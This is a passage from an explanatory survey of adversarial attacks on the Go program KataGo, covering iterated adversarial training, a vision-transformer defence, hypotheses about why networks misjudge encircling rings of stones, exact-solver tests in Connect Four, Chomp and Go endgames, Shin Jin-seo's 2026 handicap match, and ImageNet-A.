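Pelrine's own attempts at the attack suggest why it depends so much on shallow search. He won with it when KataGo used a single visit, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The loss comes only a few moves after the gift, so a slightly deeper search of that part of the board will find it. The attack works only if KataGo searches there enough to rate taking the gift highly, but not enough to find the loss that follows. With a ring, the attacker can delay the capture so that even a deeper search misses the danger.

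### Nine rounds of attack and defence

If each update protects only against known attacks, a developer could keep finding new attacks and training against them until few are left. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting with the original cyclic adversary and the undefended 2022 KataGo network. In each round, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

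About 18% of the victim's training games were against the adversary, a far higher share than in KataGo's own training. The rest were ordinary self-play games, meant to maintain its general strength. In trial runs, training on more adversary data often made the victim much weaker.

Each victim soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on, using 256 visits, and also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds when it had at least 16 visits. The victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, although these adversaries play very badly. The final victim had become slightly weaker overall. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits, though the team estimates that the final victim was still clearly superhuman.

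The ninth adversary beat the final victim in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it, including all earlier rounds, took 26% as much compute as training the victim. Every adversary in the series attacked rings, but the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it varied. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against, but the networks had to learn to defend against each one separately, or nearly so. The ninth adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never trained against.

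This adversary had trained against every intermediate version of the victim, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. The team therefore trained two more adversaries with access only to the final victim. One started from an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned to attack rings, and still ended up attacking them. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The other started from the finished original adversary and won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Both had stopped improving by the end of training.

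The first of these adversaries exploited the bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them. The joint is normally a reliable connection, because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can connect through the other side. The adversary got the victim to build several joints into its ring, surrounded the ring, and threatened to cut one. The victim connected the joint, which filled the ring's last liberty, and lost the whole ring. The victim could have escaped by capturing one of the many adversary stones that were one move from capture.

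The two new adversaries' poor results at 4,096 visits are the best evidence that any of these defences made KataGo harder to attack. But the victim is still not safe at that depth, because the ninth adversary won most of its games there. The new adversaries might also have improved with more training, since the original cyclic adversary learned to beat deep search only late in its training. Similarly, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against their victims at 16 visits or more, but the ninth adversary later beat those same victims even at 4,096 visits.

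### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

The third defence changed the network's design instead of its training examples, replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. KataGo and the other Go programs known to have the weakness all used convolutional networks, which process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. A ring can be too large for such a network to process as a whole, so this design was a plausible cause of the weakness. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. According to *Beyond the Board*, the research group's summary of the study, the team hoped this would help it judge rings correctly.

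No strong Go program of this kind existed, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch by self-play. It was weaker than convolutional KataGo with the same computing per move. They estimate that it matches the best human players at 32,768 visits and passes them at 65,536. A version with 65,536 visits and 64 parallel searches rose to ninth place on the KGS server, although searching in parallel weakened it slightly.

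The same version won two of three games against professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, the project's page on this program, it lost to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, after misplaying a complicated corner opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which its developers fixed by adding hand-written positions to the training. Li agreed to avoid that opening in a second game, and the program won.

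The original cyclic adversary, without further training, beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. An adversary trained further against the transformer won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine beat the version of the transformer that had played the professionals, and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat. Convolutional design therefore does not cause the weakness, although a much deeper transformer or some other design might avoid it.

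The team's tests on small boards make it less likely that the transformer just needed a few more layers. A network too shallow to process the whole board should do better on a smaller one, but the transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13-by-13 board. The team also built a ring by hand on an 11-by-11 board, in a position that Black wins. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. After the team changed one stone to break the ring, it gave White 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the original position correctly, giving White a 6.5% chance.

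Combining convolutional and transformer layers may help somewhat. Tseng and colleagues cite ResTNet, another research group's network with this design. It made fewer errors than a similar convolutional network on a set of positions from the cyclic attack, but it was still vulnerable.

### What the defences achieved

The table gives the main results. Every adversary used 600 visits per move, and its compute figure includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from. The original adversary's compute is listed as 10% of KataGo's training compute, rather than the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues have a higher estimate of the compute used to train KataGo.

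| Victim | Attack | Attacker's training compute as a share of the victim's | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 13% | 4,096 | 65% |
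| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 13% | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary, cyclic | 26% | 4,096 | 59% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary, cyclic | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New adversary, bamboo joints | 5% | 512 | 81% |
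| After nine rounds | New adversary, bamboo joints | 5% | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 393% | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

None of the defended programs meets the human standard. An amateur could avoid these losses almost every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured, or by not giving away two stones. The programs also do poorly on the search measure, since each victim needed more extra search to start winning against the strongest adversaries than against a copy of itself. The gift and bamboo-joint attacks are exceptions, because deeper search quickly defeats both.

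The compute shares for the transformer exceed 100% because it was trained for only 563 V100-days, while the original adversary alone had taken 2,223. Retraining that adversary against the transformer added 409 V100-days, about 73% of the compute used to train the transformer, which is a large share compared with the other attacks. For the May 2024 network, the team showed that 9% of the victim's training compute was enough to win more than half the games even at 65,536 visits.

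Defending against a known attack took much less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 V100-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. But the defender has to anticipate every method that works, while the attacker needs only one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker.

The results with rings largely match the lasting-gap reading's predictions about patches. A human player who understood one version of the attack would almost certainly defend against them all, but the networks had to be trained on each version. Two other findings give some support to the separate-problem reading: the gift attack exploits an unrelated mistake, and new adversaries had trouble against deep search after nine rounds.

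These experiments also do not show how much training would be enough. A modest number of examples was not enough, even when nearly a fifth of the training games were against an adversary. But the nine adversaries all descended from a single attack, so the final victim had trained against many variations on a few ideas. A network trained on a much wider range of rings might learn the general rule.

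### Remedies the study left untested

Tseng and colleagues suggest training on far more attacks, since the Go programs they tested could handle any attack that stayed fixed. But finding new attacks takes a lot of computation. They propose looking for more efficient methods, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal signals during training so that nobody has to find a complete attack each time.

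Another proposal is to replace ordinary self-play. Both sides in self-play evaluate positions the same way, so neither has much incentive to build a ring that both evaluate as safe. A method called PSRO keeps a population of players and trains new ones to beat mixtures of the old, which might produce a ring-building opponent without anyone designing one. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, uses a different method that aims directly at play no opponent can exploit. Stratego has a larger tree of possible games than Go, so size alone need not rule out such methods.

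The team also suggests letting the victim program keep learning while someone attacks it. The attacker would then face an opponent that adapts, as a human champion does. This would make attacks harder to develop but would not necessarily teach the program how to judge rings. The program could become safer by changing faster than attackers can follow, while still misjudging positions that nobody has tried.

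### KataGo in late 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since May 2024, the date of the last network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. That network was the strongest of its size, but KataGo's developers began releasing a series of larger, stronger networks the same month. Tseng's team left these out because supporting them would have required extra engineering work.

In July 2026, volunteers were still contributing about 133,000 self-play games a week, according to KataGo's training site. The strongest network with a reliable rating was an even larger one that an outside contributor had trained with the company ZhiziGo and released in April 2026.

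KataGo then moved to transformers. The Go analysis service AI Sensei announced the change in a notice titled *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, which was online by early August. The notice reports significantly stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but it reports no tests against adversaries. By late August, KaTrain, a program for playing and studying with KataGo, included KataGo version 1.18.1.

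The earlier transformer experiment is a reason not to assume that the new design removes the weakness, but it isn't a direct test, because that program was much weaker and trained without KataGo's hand-written positions. The newest network targeted by the published attacks described above is the one from May 2024. Whether anyone has published an attack on a later network has not been checked, so the lack of one here is not evidence that the newer networks are safe.

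## Why Go networks misjudge encircling groups

David Wu already knew that Go networks misjudge large rings of stones when Wang and colleagues, unaware of this, trained their adversary. In RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu says he tested other Go programs in 2020 or 2021. He thinks the networks learned a faulty way of counting liberties, but replied "Definitely it's not proven!" when RobertJasiek asked how he could know this without reverse-engineering a network.

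### Editing one connection at a time

Most of Wu's evidence comes from changing positions slightly and checking KataGo's predictions. The network predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so he could see which groups it predicted would survive. He made and broke connections, filled in eyes, and added and removed liberties. Across many positions, the large error appeared when he added a connection that closed a group into a ring, but not when he merely surrounded a group or changed the status of neighbouring groups without changing the correct result of the race.

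Wu illustrated this with three positions in the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. In one, a ring of stones surrounds an enemy group, and KataGo misjudges the ring. In the other two, the surrounding stones enclose the enemy group just as completely but don't form a closed ring, because the two sides' stones cut across each other at one point. KataGo has no trouble with either. The results were the same whether the surrounding stones had most of their liberties on the outside or shared them with the group inside.

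The explainer questioned whether rings fully explain the failure, since KataGo solves simpler life-and-death problems in which some liberties lie inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his view that the ring is what matters, because KataGo handles inside liberties when there is no large ring and consistently fails when there is one.

### Counting the same liberties again

Wu hypothesizes that the network misjudges encircling groups because of how information moves across the board. Each convolution draws only on a point and its immediate neighbours, so information crosses the board one step at a time, over dozens of steps. Wu compares this to a game of telephone.

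He suggests that the network learns to pass liberty counts along connected stones. Consider a stone in the middle of a horizontal line, with one empty point above it. If a count of 3 arrives from the east, the network adds the stone's own liberty and passes 4 to the west. If a count of 1 arrives from the west, it passes 2 to the east. In symbols, the count passed from stone s to a neighbouring stone t is

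m(s→t) = e(s) + [sum of m(u→s) over every connected neighbour u of s except t]

where e(s) is the number of empty points next to s. Wu's version also subtracts something when one empty point touches the same group from several sides.

This way of counting liberties works if the group branches like a tree, because every branch ends and the count stops growing. A ring has no end, so the count returns to the stones where it started and adds their liberties again.

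In a hypothetical capturing race, KataGo has a ring of 20 stones with four liberties, and the enemy group inside has five, so the ring will lose whoever moves first. But counting the ring's liberties in one direction only gives a total of 4 after one circuit, 8 after two and 12 after three. At 12 to 5 the race looks easily won, so KataGo plays elsewhere.

If the opponent fills two of the ring's liberties, the true count falls to 2 and the inflated count to 6, which is still more than 5. The inflated count indicates a loss only when the ring has one liberty left, just before the capture. In real games, KataGo's estimates often drop sharply at about that point. Three circuits of this ring would take 60 steps. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked could do this, since it has 40 blocks and a block normally contains two convolutions.

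To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones and empty points it had already included. Wu compares the error to a common programming mistake, in which a program follows links without marking the places it has visited. Such a program works until the links form a loop. The correct definition of a group's liberties is simpler to state, but applying it takes extra memory. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no difficulty because a few layers can cover the whole shape and training includes huge numbers of these rings.

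Wu has some evidence that information passes from neighbour to neighbour in this way. Years earlier, he had trained networks too shallow to carry information across the whole board. When a large group had one or two eyes, these networks predicted that the stones near the eyes would survive, but their predictions became uncertain for stones in the same chain beyond a certain distance. This doesn't show that a deeper network counts liberties twice, which the hypothesis also claims.

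KataGo's network receives separately calculated liberty counts as an input, so it should not need to work them out, which fits the simplest version of the hypothesis poorly. Its developers added the counts to deal with an earlier problem, in which programs overlooked captures of very large groups. But a race often depends on several strings that are not yet solidly connected, and on how many moves it takes to capture them all, so the network still has to combine information along the group. Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo misjudged a ring with one stone missing, which suggests that the network treats stones as linked before they touch.

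The hypothesis also predicts that KataGo overrates its opponent's rings, since the double counting would not depend on who owns the stones. Players in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* noticed such errors. When the adversary had a large ring that KataGo could simply have killed, KataGo sometimes started a complicated fight or played elsewhere. One poster argued that mistakes about both players' rings suggest there is a concept the network has not learned.

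### How rarely such rings occur

Wu estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years. The faulty rule would therefore give the right answer in more than 99.9% of games, so training would do little to replace it with a rule that is harder to learn.

Before anyone had tested a transformer, he was over 70% confident that this account is broadly right, or at least that the main cause is the network's design combined with a shortage of examples.

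KataGo's later training supports the claim that examples were scarce. Rings were added to a few tenths of a percent of self-play games, and within two months the network's predictions for many ring positions had changed dramatically and were still improving. Wu inferred that rings had previously appeared in a much smaller share of games. He had also spent hours adding contrasting examples by hand, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties, so that the network could not do well by treating every ring as weak.

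At first, the network improved mainly at positions a few moves before the ring's capture. Wu expected the improvement to spread to earlier positions over successive networks, but warned that a player could still win by making the loss inevitable much earlier. Some arrangements of stones also seemed harder to learn than others.

### Signals inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo by comparing its activations, the numbers each layer produces, on pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, from a game a team member played against KataGo, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. The change affects the score by at most one point and leaves the groups' liberties, their true status and the best next moves the same. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently.

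Each main layer has 256 channels, each holding one number for every point on the board. The activations for the two positions were fairly similar at layer 25, but at layer 26 two or three channels differed strongly across the whole board. The team then gave the ring position to the original network and to one trained on Wu's ring positions. The same channels differed strongly between the two networks, so this training had changed the network's signals in much the same way as breaking the ring did.

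Other pairs gave similar results. The channels also stood out in a simple position the team built by hand. When the ring was safe anyway, the difference was smaller. As a control, the team made an equally small change to a position where the ring was already broken, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

Wang and colleagues say that the channels at layer 26 seem to be the most strongly affected but may not be the root cause of the error. They base this on a comparison of nine versions of the network from before and after the ring training started, which differed little up to about layer 11. The most recent version began to differ clearly around layer 16, and the gap became pronounced at layers 21 and 22.

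The study locates a signal that changes with the ring, but it doesn't show what the signal represents. A liberty count would presumably be concentrated along the ring, whereas these channels changed everywhere on the board. They could carry a later result of the error, such as the estimate of who is winning. The team did not alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, which would have been a stronger test of cause. The results fit double counting, but they also fit other explanations in which the network processes rings differently from other groups.

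### What the transformer's failure rules out

Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer in place of a convolutional network, and it still lost to cyclic attacks, so convolution alone probably doesn't cause the error. They suggest that the cause is self-play training or deep learning more generally.

This counts against only part of Wu's account. He had said beforehand that he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with rings. A transformer still has to work out which stones are connected, and it could learn a similar shortcut that fails on loops. The result shows that a network can have the weakness without convolution, but the two designs may fail for different reasons, and the choice of design may still make a difference.

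*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2024) provides evidence that a network's architecture does make a difference. It compares two ten-block networks trained on the same million games between strong human players. One used only convolutional blocks, and the other, the ResTNet design that Tseng and colleagues cited, replaced three of them with transformer blocks.

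The team tested both networks on 24 positions containing rings from the original adversary's games. Each network predicted who would own the stones, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. Always predicting 0, which favours neither side, would give an error of 1. The convolutional network therefore often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence. ResTNet did much better, but on average it was no more accurate than always predicting 0.

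Each network then played 30 games against the adversary from each position. The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and ResTNet in 24%. ResTNet was also the stronger player in general, which may explain part of the difference. The adversary had trained only against KataGo, so these results don't show how ResTNet would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

### The case against self-play

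The main alternative to Wu's explanation is that the training method is at fault. If a network overrates rings, neither side in self-play attacks them, so the rings survive and the results seem to confirm the network's judgement. Tseng and colleagues suggest that playing only against an equal opponent that reasons in the same way may discourage exploration and leave a program stuck with a rule like this.

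This explains how a program could play millions of games without discovering the danger, and it applies equally to convolutional networks and transformers. It also fits Wu's account, since self-play would be one reason examples of captured rings are so rare.

Go networks can misjudge encircling groups even without self-play training. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from games between people, who presumably can judge rings, and still misjudged them badly. Large, vulnerable rings hardly ever occur in either those human games or KataGo's training. The comparison is imperfect because the convolutional network was much smaller than KataGo's, and some of its mistakes may reflect weaker play.

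Rarity doesn't explain everything either, because Go programs also have a well-known weakness with ladders, which are common. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the result depends on whether the chase runs into the edge or into other stones. Beginners learn ladders early, and Ju and colleagues collected 1,655,000 ladder positions from the human games.

Researchers tested what a convolutional network and ResTNet had learned about ladders by freezing each network and training only a small added output to predict whether the chased group would escape. The output was right 59% of the time on the convolutional network and 80% on ResTNet. Half the groups escaped, so always giving the same answer would have scored 50%. Convolutional networks can evidently do poorly on long chains of connected steps even when examples are plentiful. KataGo avoids the problem because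 its developers added a separate ladder calculation as an input.

A commenter on the LessWrong explainer suggested that poor network design and self-play could reinforce each other. A network that cannot recognise rings in general might learn to guard against them in one corner, then forget this while learning about the next, so the attacker could exploit the same weakness in one corner after another indefinitely. Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds of training did not show this kind of forgetting, since later victims could still beat the earlier adversaries.

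### Later work on Go networks

Researchers have studied the inner workings of chess networks more than those of Go networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess network, lists studies of what concepts such networks represent and whether they look ahead. For Go, it mentions Haoxing Du's 2023 study of the program Leela Zero. Du used the logit lens, a technique that treats a network's intermediate layers as if they were its final output, but only to measure how far the results diverged.

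Du said in the LessWrong discussion that she had not looked into the cyclic attack. A group of researchers had studied a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far. She still expected a rough explanation of the attack would not be hard to find.

Ju and colleagues offer a partial view of what ResTNet learned. Its transformer blocks assign weights that show how strongly each point draws on every other point. In one example, the weights highlighted only the white stones that would survive to the end of the game, even though they were scattered across the board. In another, they highlighted the stones involved in a ladder. These are selected examples, and the team did not test whether changing the weights would change the network's judgement.

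None of this work identifies a procedure for counting liberties, and there may be no single procedure. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites research suggesting that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb instead of one general method. KataGo may judge groups similarly, using several rules that give the same answer on ordinary shapes but all fail on large rings.

### A missing rule, too few examples, or both

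Two causes together fit the evidence best. The networks learned an easy rule that fails on rings, and ordinary games almost never corrected it. Adding rings to training stopped the original attack, but the next adversaries won with rings of different shapes and sizes. If too few examples were the only cause, a moderate number of rings should have fixed the problem. Instead, the networks seem to have learned exceptions for particular arrangements without replacing the rule. They did improve, so the correct judgement isn't simply beyond them.

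A poster in the *How To Beat KataGo* thread was more hopeful. The known weaknesses fall into clear categories, such as passing too early, misjudging large groups with few liberties and misjudging rings, so the poster thought a program might learn to correct them one by one until no obvious ones remain. It would not need a perfect rule for each, because search could correct the remaining errors once the network judged these positions roughly correctly. This view fits the attacks that failed against deeper search after nine rounds of training, but not the ninth adversary, which still won most of its games at 4,096 visits.

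To separate these possibilities more clearly, researchers could train a network on rings of certain shapes in certain parts of the board, then test it on rings it had never seen. If the network succeeded, that would suggest it had learned the general rule and that the original problem was mainly a lack of examples. If it failed, and kept failing as the training rings became more varied, the difficulty would lie in how these networks learn.

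## Errors that appear without a trained attacker

Errors in ordinary games and on ordinary photographs help decide between the two readings, because vulnerability to attack cannot explain them. In most Go positions, though, nobody can be certain when KataGo has missed the best move, because no person or program is a reliable enough judge. Researchers have therefore turned to games and positions that a computer can solve exactly.

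### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu's *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) trained small programs by AlphaZero's method to play Connect Four and Chomp, and checked their moves against exact solvers. In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with every square below and to the right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses.

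The Chomp solver gives every position s a value called a Grundy number:

g(s) = the smallest of 0, 1, 2, … that is not the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move

A position with a value g of 0 is lost for the player to move, and any other position is won. The losing square alone has the value 0, so two squares in a row have the value 1. An L of three squares with the losing square at its corner has the value 0, because either sensible move leaves two squares in a line, which have the value 1. To win at Chomp, a player has to leave the opponent a position with the value 0 on every turn.

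Kong and colleagues recorded 60 complete games of each type of program playing itself, spread over three training runs. They also tested the programs on positions reached by random moves. The standard version learned only from self-play. Another version also received the solver's best moves during training but couldn't use the solver when it played.

| Game | Training | Moves matching the solver | Games without an error | Correct on random positions |
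|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | Self-play and solver's moves | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Self-play | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | Self-play and solver's moves | 94.8% | 34 of 60 | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Self-play | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | Self-play and solver's moves | 100% | 60 of 60 | 29 of 35 |

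The Connect Four figures somewhat overstate the programs' weakness, because the solver ranks quick wins and slow losses higher, so a move can count as an error without changing who should win. In the study's sample game for the standard program, eight of 39 moves were errors by this measure, and five of them changed the theoretical result. In Chomp, the solver identifies a best move only in won positions, so every error throws away a win. The standard program made such an error on the first move of every game on both boards.

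On square Chomp boards, the same kind of program played perfectly in the sample games by using a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the losing square, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then answers each of the opponent's moves in one with the same move in the other. Adding one column to the board removes this symmetry, and the program did not find an alternative until most of the board was gone.

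The results with the solver's moves suggest that the networks could represent much better play, but that self-play did not lead them to it. One reason, according to Kong and colleagues, is that in 14% of theoretically lost Connect Four positions, the player went on to win because the opponent failed to take advantage. A network trained on such results learns to rate lost positions as won, much as KataGo's self-play may have confirmed its judgement of rings. On the larger Chomp board, the program trained with the solver's moves played complete games perfectly but was wrong in six of 35 random positions. It had learned the positions that its own play led to and was less reliable elsewhere.

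These were small research models, and Kong and colleagues do not report testing them against people. The Chomp programs trained on 7,000 games, about as many as KataGo's volunteers produce in nine hours. The programs also used a fixed amount of search, so the study does not show how many of the errors more search would remove. It shows that training by self-play can produce these errors, but it is weak evidence about superhuman programs.

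### Nim and the problem of parity

In Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. The winning strategy depends on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, and only the middle column has an odd number of ones. Taking two objects from the heap of three is a winning move because it leaves 001, 100 and 101, where every column has an even number.

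A rule like this is hard to learn from examples because knowing only part of the position helps little. Overlooking one heap can make an even column look odd, and removing even one object turns a lost position into a won one. In Go, by contrast, a rough impression of who has more territory is often a good guide to who is winning.

According to Kong and colleagues, Zhou and Riis argued in 2022 that programs trained like AlphaZero can become "champions" that beat their opponents at such games without becoming "experts" that know the right move in every position. Riis later proposed giving the network several recent positions instead of only the current one, since in Nim the change from one position to the next reveals part of the rule. Kong and colleagues tried this on Chomp and got no improvement. The program matched the solver on 48% of moves on the smaller board and 46% on the larger.

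A person can memorise the Nim rule in a few minutes, so failing to learn it is a good example of a gap unlike human ones. But people mostly learn the rule by being told it, and someone who had only played Nim, however often, might never discover it either.

### KataGo on exactly solved endgames

Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, ran a test of this kind on KataGo, using an exact solver to check its moves in endgame puzzles. Near the end of a Go game, the remaining contested areas are often separate, so a solver can work out the exact value of each area and combine them. They began with 22 problems from the book *Mathematical Go*, by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each problem, White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used a version of the same problems with clearer boundaries between the areas, and two larger sets of mostly easier positions.

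The table shows the share of positions in which KataGo chose a correct move, averaged over five runs. The strong network has 18 blocks, and the weak one is much smaller, with six.

| Positions | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 original problems | 40.0% | 43.6% | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| 22 modified problems | 35.5% | 40.9% | 61.8% | 77.3% |
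| 126 from perfectly played games | 78.4% | 84.0% | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| 371 from parts of one problem | 95.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The stronger network made fewer errors on every set, and a little search reduced them further. Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily on the harder problems but reached only about 60% accuracy. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. With this much search, the strong network is far beyond any human player in ordinary games, yet it still failed to solve several of the problems.

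In one problem, the only winning move is at the point K1. KataGo suggested three different losing moves in different searches, and after 25,600 visits almost all its search was focused on one of them. In another, it chose a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one as it searched further. It gave the winning and losing moves similar chances of success, so extra search did little to separate them. Husna and Müller trace many of the mistakes to long corridors of territory whose values are nearly equal. KataGo often chooses a simple capture that is worth slightly less.

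The researchers also had KataGo play out positions against the solver, using 500 visits per move. KataGo kept its win in 90.8% of games from the perfectly played set and in every game from the easier set. The solver only played correctly and was not trained to exploit KataGo.

Other strong programs have fallen short in similar tests. Husna and Müller cite an analysis of the board game Awari, which found that two top programs, previously assumed to be nearly perfect, chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time. They also cite work on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program, in which more training and search removed many endgame errors but left the program far from mastering some five-piece endings.

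KataGo's endgame mistakes are a real gap in competence, but a different kind from its misjudgement of rings. KataGo can lose more than a hundred points when a ring is captured, and a beginner could often see how to save it. In the endgame puzzles, half a point decides the game. Husna and Müller did not test people on the puzzles, and there is no reason to think that an amateur would do better. The results show that superhuman play is far from perfect, but they don't show that people would avoid its errors. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program misplayed a corner opening against Ryan Li, also without a trained adversary, and that mistake is closer to one people would avoid.

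### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026, the best human Go player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo in Seoul under ordinary conditions apart from a handicap. He took two stones, a head start of about 18 points, and won 2–1. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four graphics cards. KataGo also had to stop computing during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

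Shin had not prepared for KataGo's second move in the first game, and he resigned after 245 moves. He won the second game by 4.5 points. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that he followed a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room to create complications. He later cut a large white group in two and won the resulting fight. He won the third game by 11.5 points, and his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, The Korea Times reports.

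None of these accounts mentions any of the known exploits. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* says Shin tried to encircle KataGo's central group in the first game, which sounds a little like the cyclic attack. But surrounding a group is a normal way to attack in Go, the report doesn't mention a ring, and the attempt failed.

Shin's own explanation is that when KataGo is behind, it keeps choosing the move it rates highest, even if that means losing slowly, whereas a person will often try a risky move and hope the opponent answers it badly. In Seoul Shinmun's interview *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다* (2026), he says that he planned his defensive play around this habit of KataGo's. The habit may be a real weakness in handicap games, where the stronger side needs the opponent to make mistakes, but it doesn't make KataGo lose from a winning position,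 as the cyclic attack does. Broadcasters' estimates gave Shin a 99% chance of winning before the first move of each game, so KataGo could lose without making any serious error.

According to Son, Shin said before the match that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". This is probably right about ordinary play, but taken literally it conflicts with the cyclic attack, which Pelrine used to beat a superhuman KataGo bot after giving it nine stones. Shin, a far stronger player, needed two stones in his favour. The difference between those handicaps gives only a rough idea of how much it helps to know about one blind spot, because the two men faced different versions of KataGo, and it is unclear from the match reports whether the 2026 version still misjudges rings.

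Three games are also too few to measure Shin's strength. If his chance of winning each game were 25%, he would still win at least two of three about 16% of the time. He told reporters afterwards that he could not confidently say he would beat KataGo consistently with two stones. Accounts of his practice games differ. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’* quotes him as saying that he began to win more of them once he prepared seriously, but he told Seoul Shinmun that he had never beaten even a weaker KataGo with two stones before the match.

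The match therefore provides some evidence about the average gap between KataGo and the best human, but very little about KataGo's worst case. Vulnerable rings are so rare in ordinary play that we can infer little from three games without a ring disaster.

### Photographs that classifiers get wrong

Researchers can collect thousands of natural failures from image classifiers. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ImageNet-A with their paper *Natural Adversarial Examples*. They gathered photographs from the web of objects in 200 of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled images. They discarded every photograph that a common network, ResNet-50, classified correctly, and kept 7,500 of the rest. In one of them, the network identified a dragonfly as a manhole cover with 99% confidence. Nobody had altered the photographs, so these failures differ from those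 that an optimiser produces by adjusting pixels.

Other networks of the time failed on the same photographs. DenseNet-121, which had no part in the selection, got about 2% of them right. Two years later, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million images and their captions, got 77.1%. Google's CoCa reached 90.2% in 2022, and Meta's Perception Encoder reached 92.6% in 2025. Most of these errors, which had looked like a basic defect of image classifiers, disappeared within a few years, although nobody had set out to fix the errors on those particular photographs.

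Part of this improvement comes from how the photographs were chosen. Suppose two models each misclassify 25% of a large pool of images, and their errors are unrelated. The first model scores 0% on the images it gets wrong, and the second scores 75% on those same images, although the two are equally accurate on the full pool. Choosing images that one model gets wrong therefore favours any later model that makes different mistakes.

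This advantage was small for networks of the same type and training because they shared most of their errors, as DenseNet-121's 2% shows. It could be much larger for CLIP, which learned from different data. The version of CLIP that scored 77.1% on ImageNet-A and an older network, ResNet-101, both scored 76.2% on the ordinary ImageNet test. ResNet-101 scored only 2.7% on ImageNet-A. Those figures alone could mean that CLIP made about as many mistakes as ResNet-101, but on different pictures.

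Results on ObjectNet make that explanation less likely. ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, and its makers did not select them by whether a model failed. ResNet-101 scored 32.6% on it and CLIP scored 72.3%, so CLIP was better at handling unfamiliar views and did not just make different errors.

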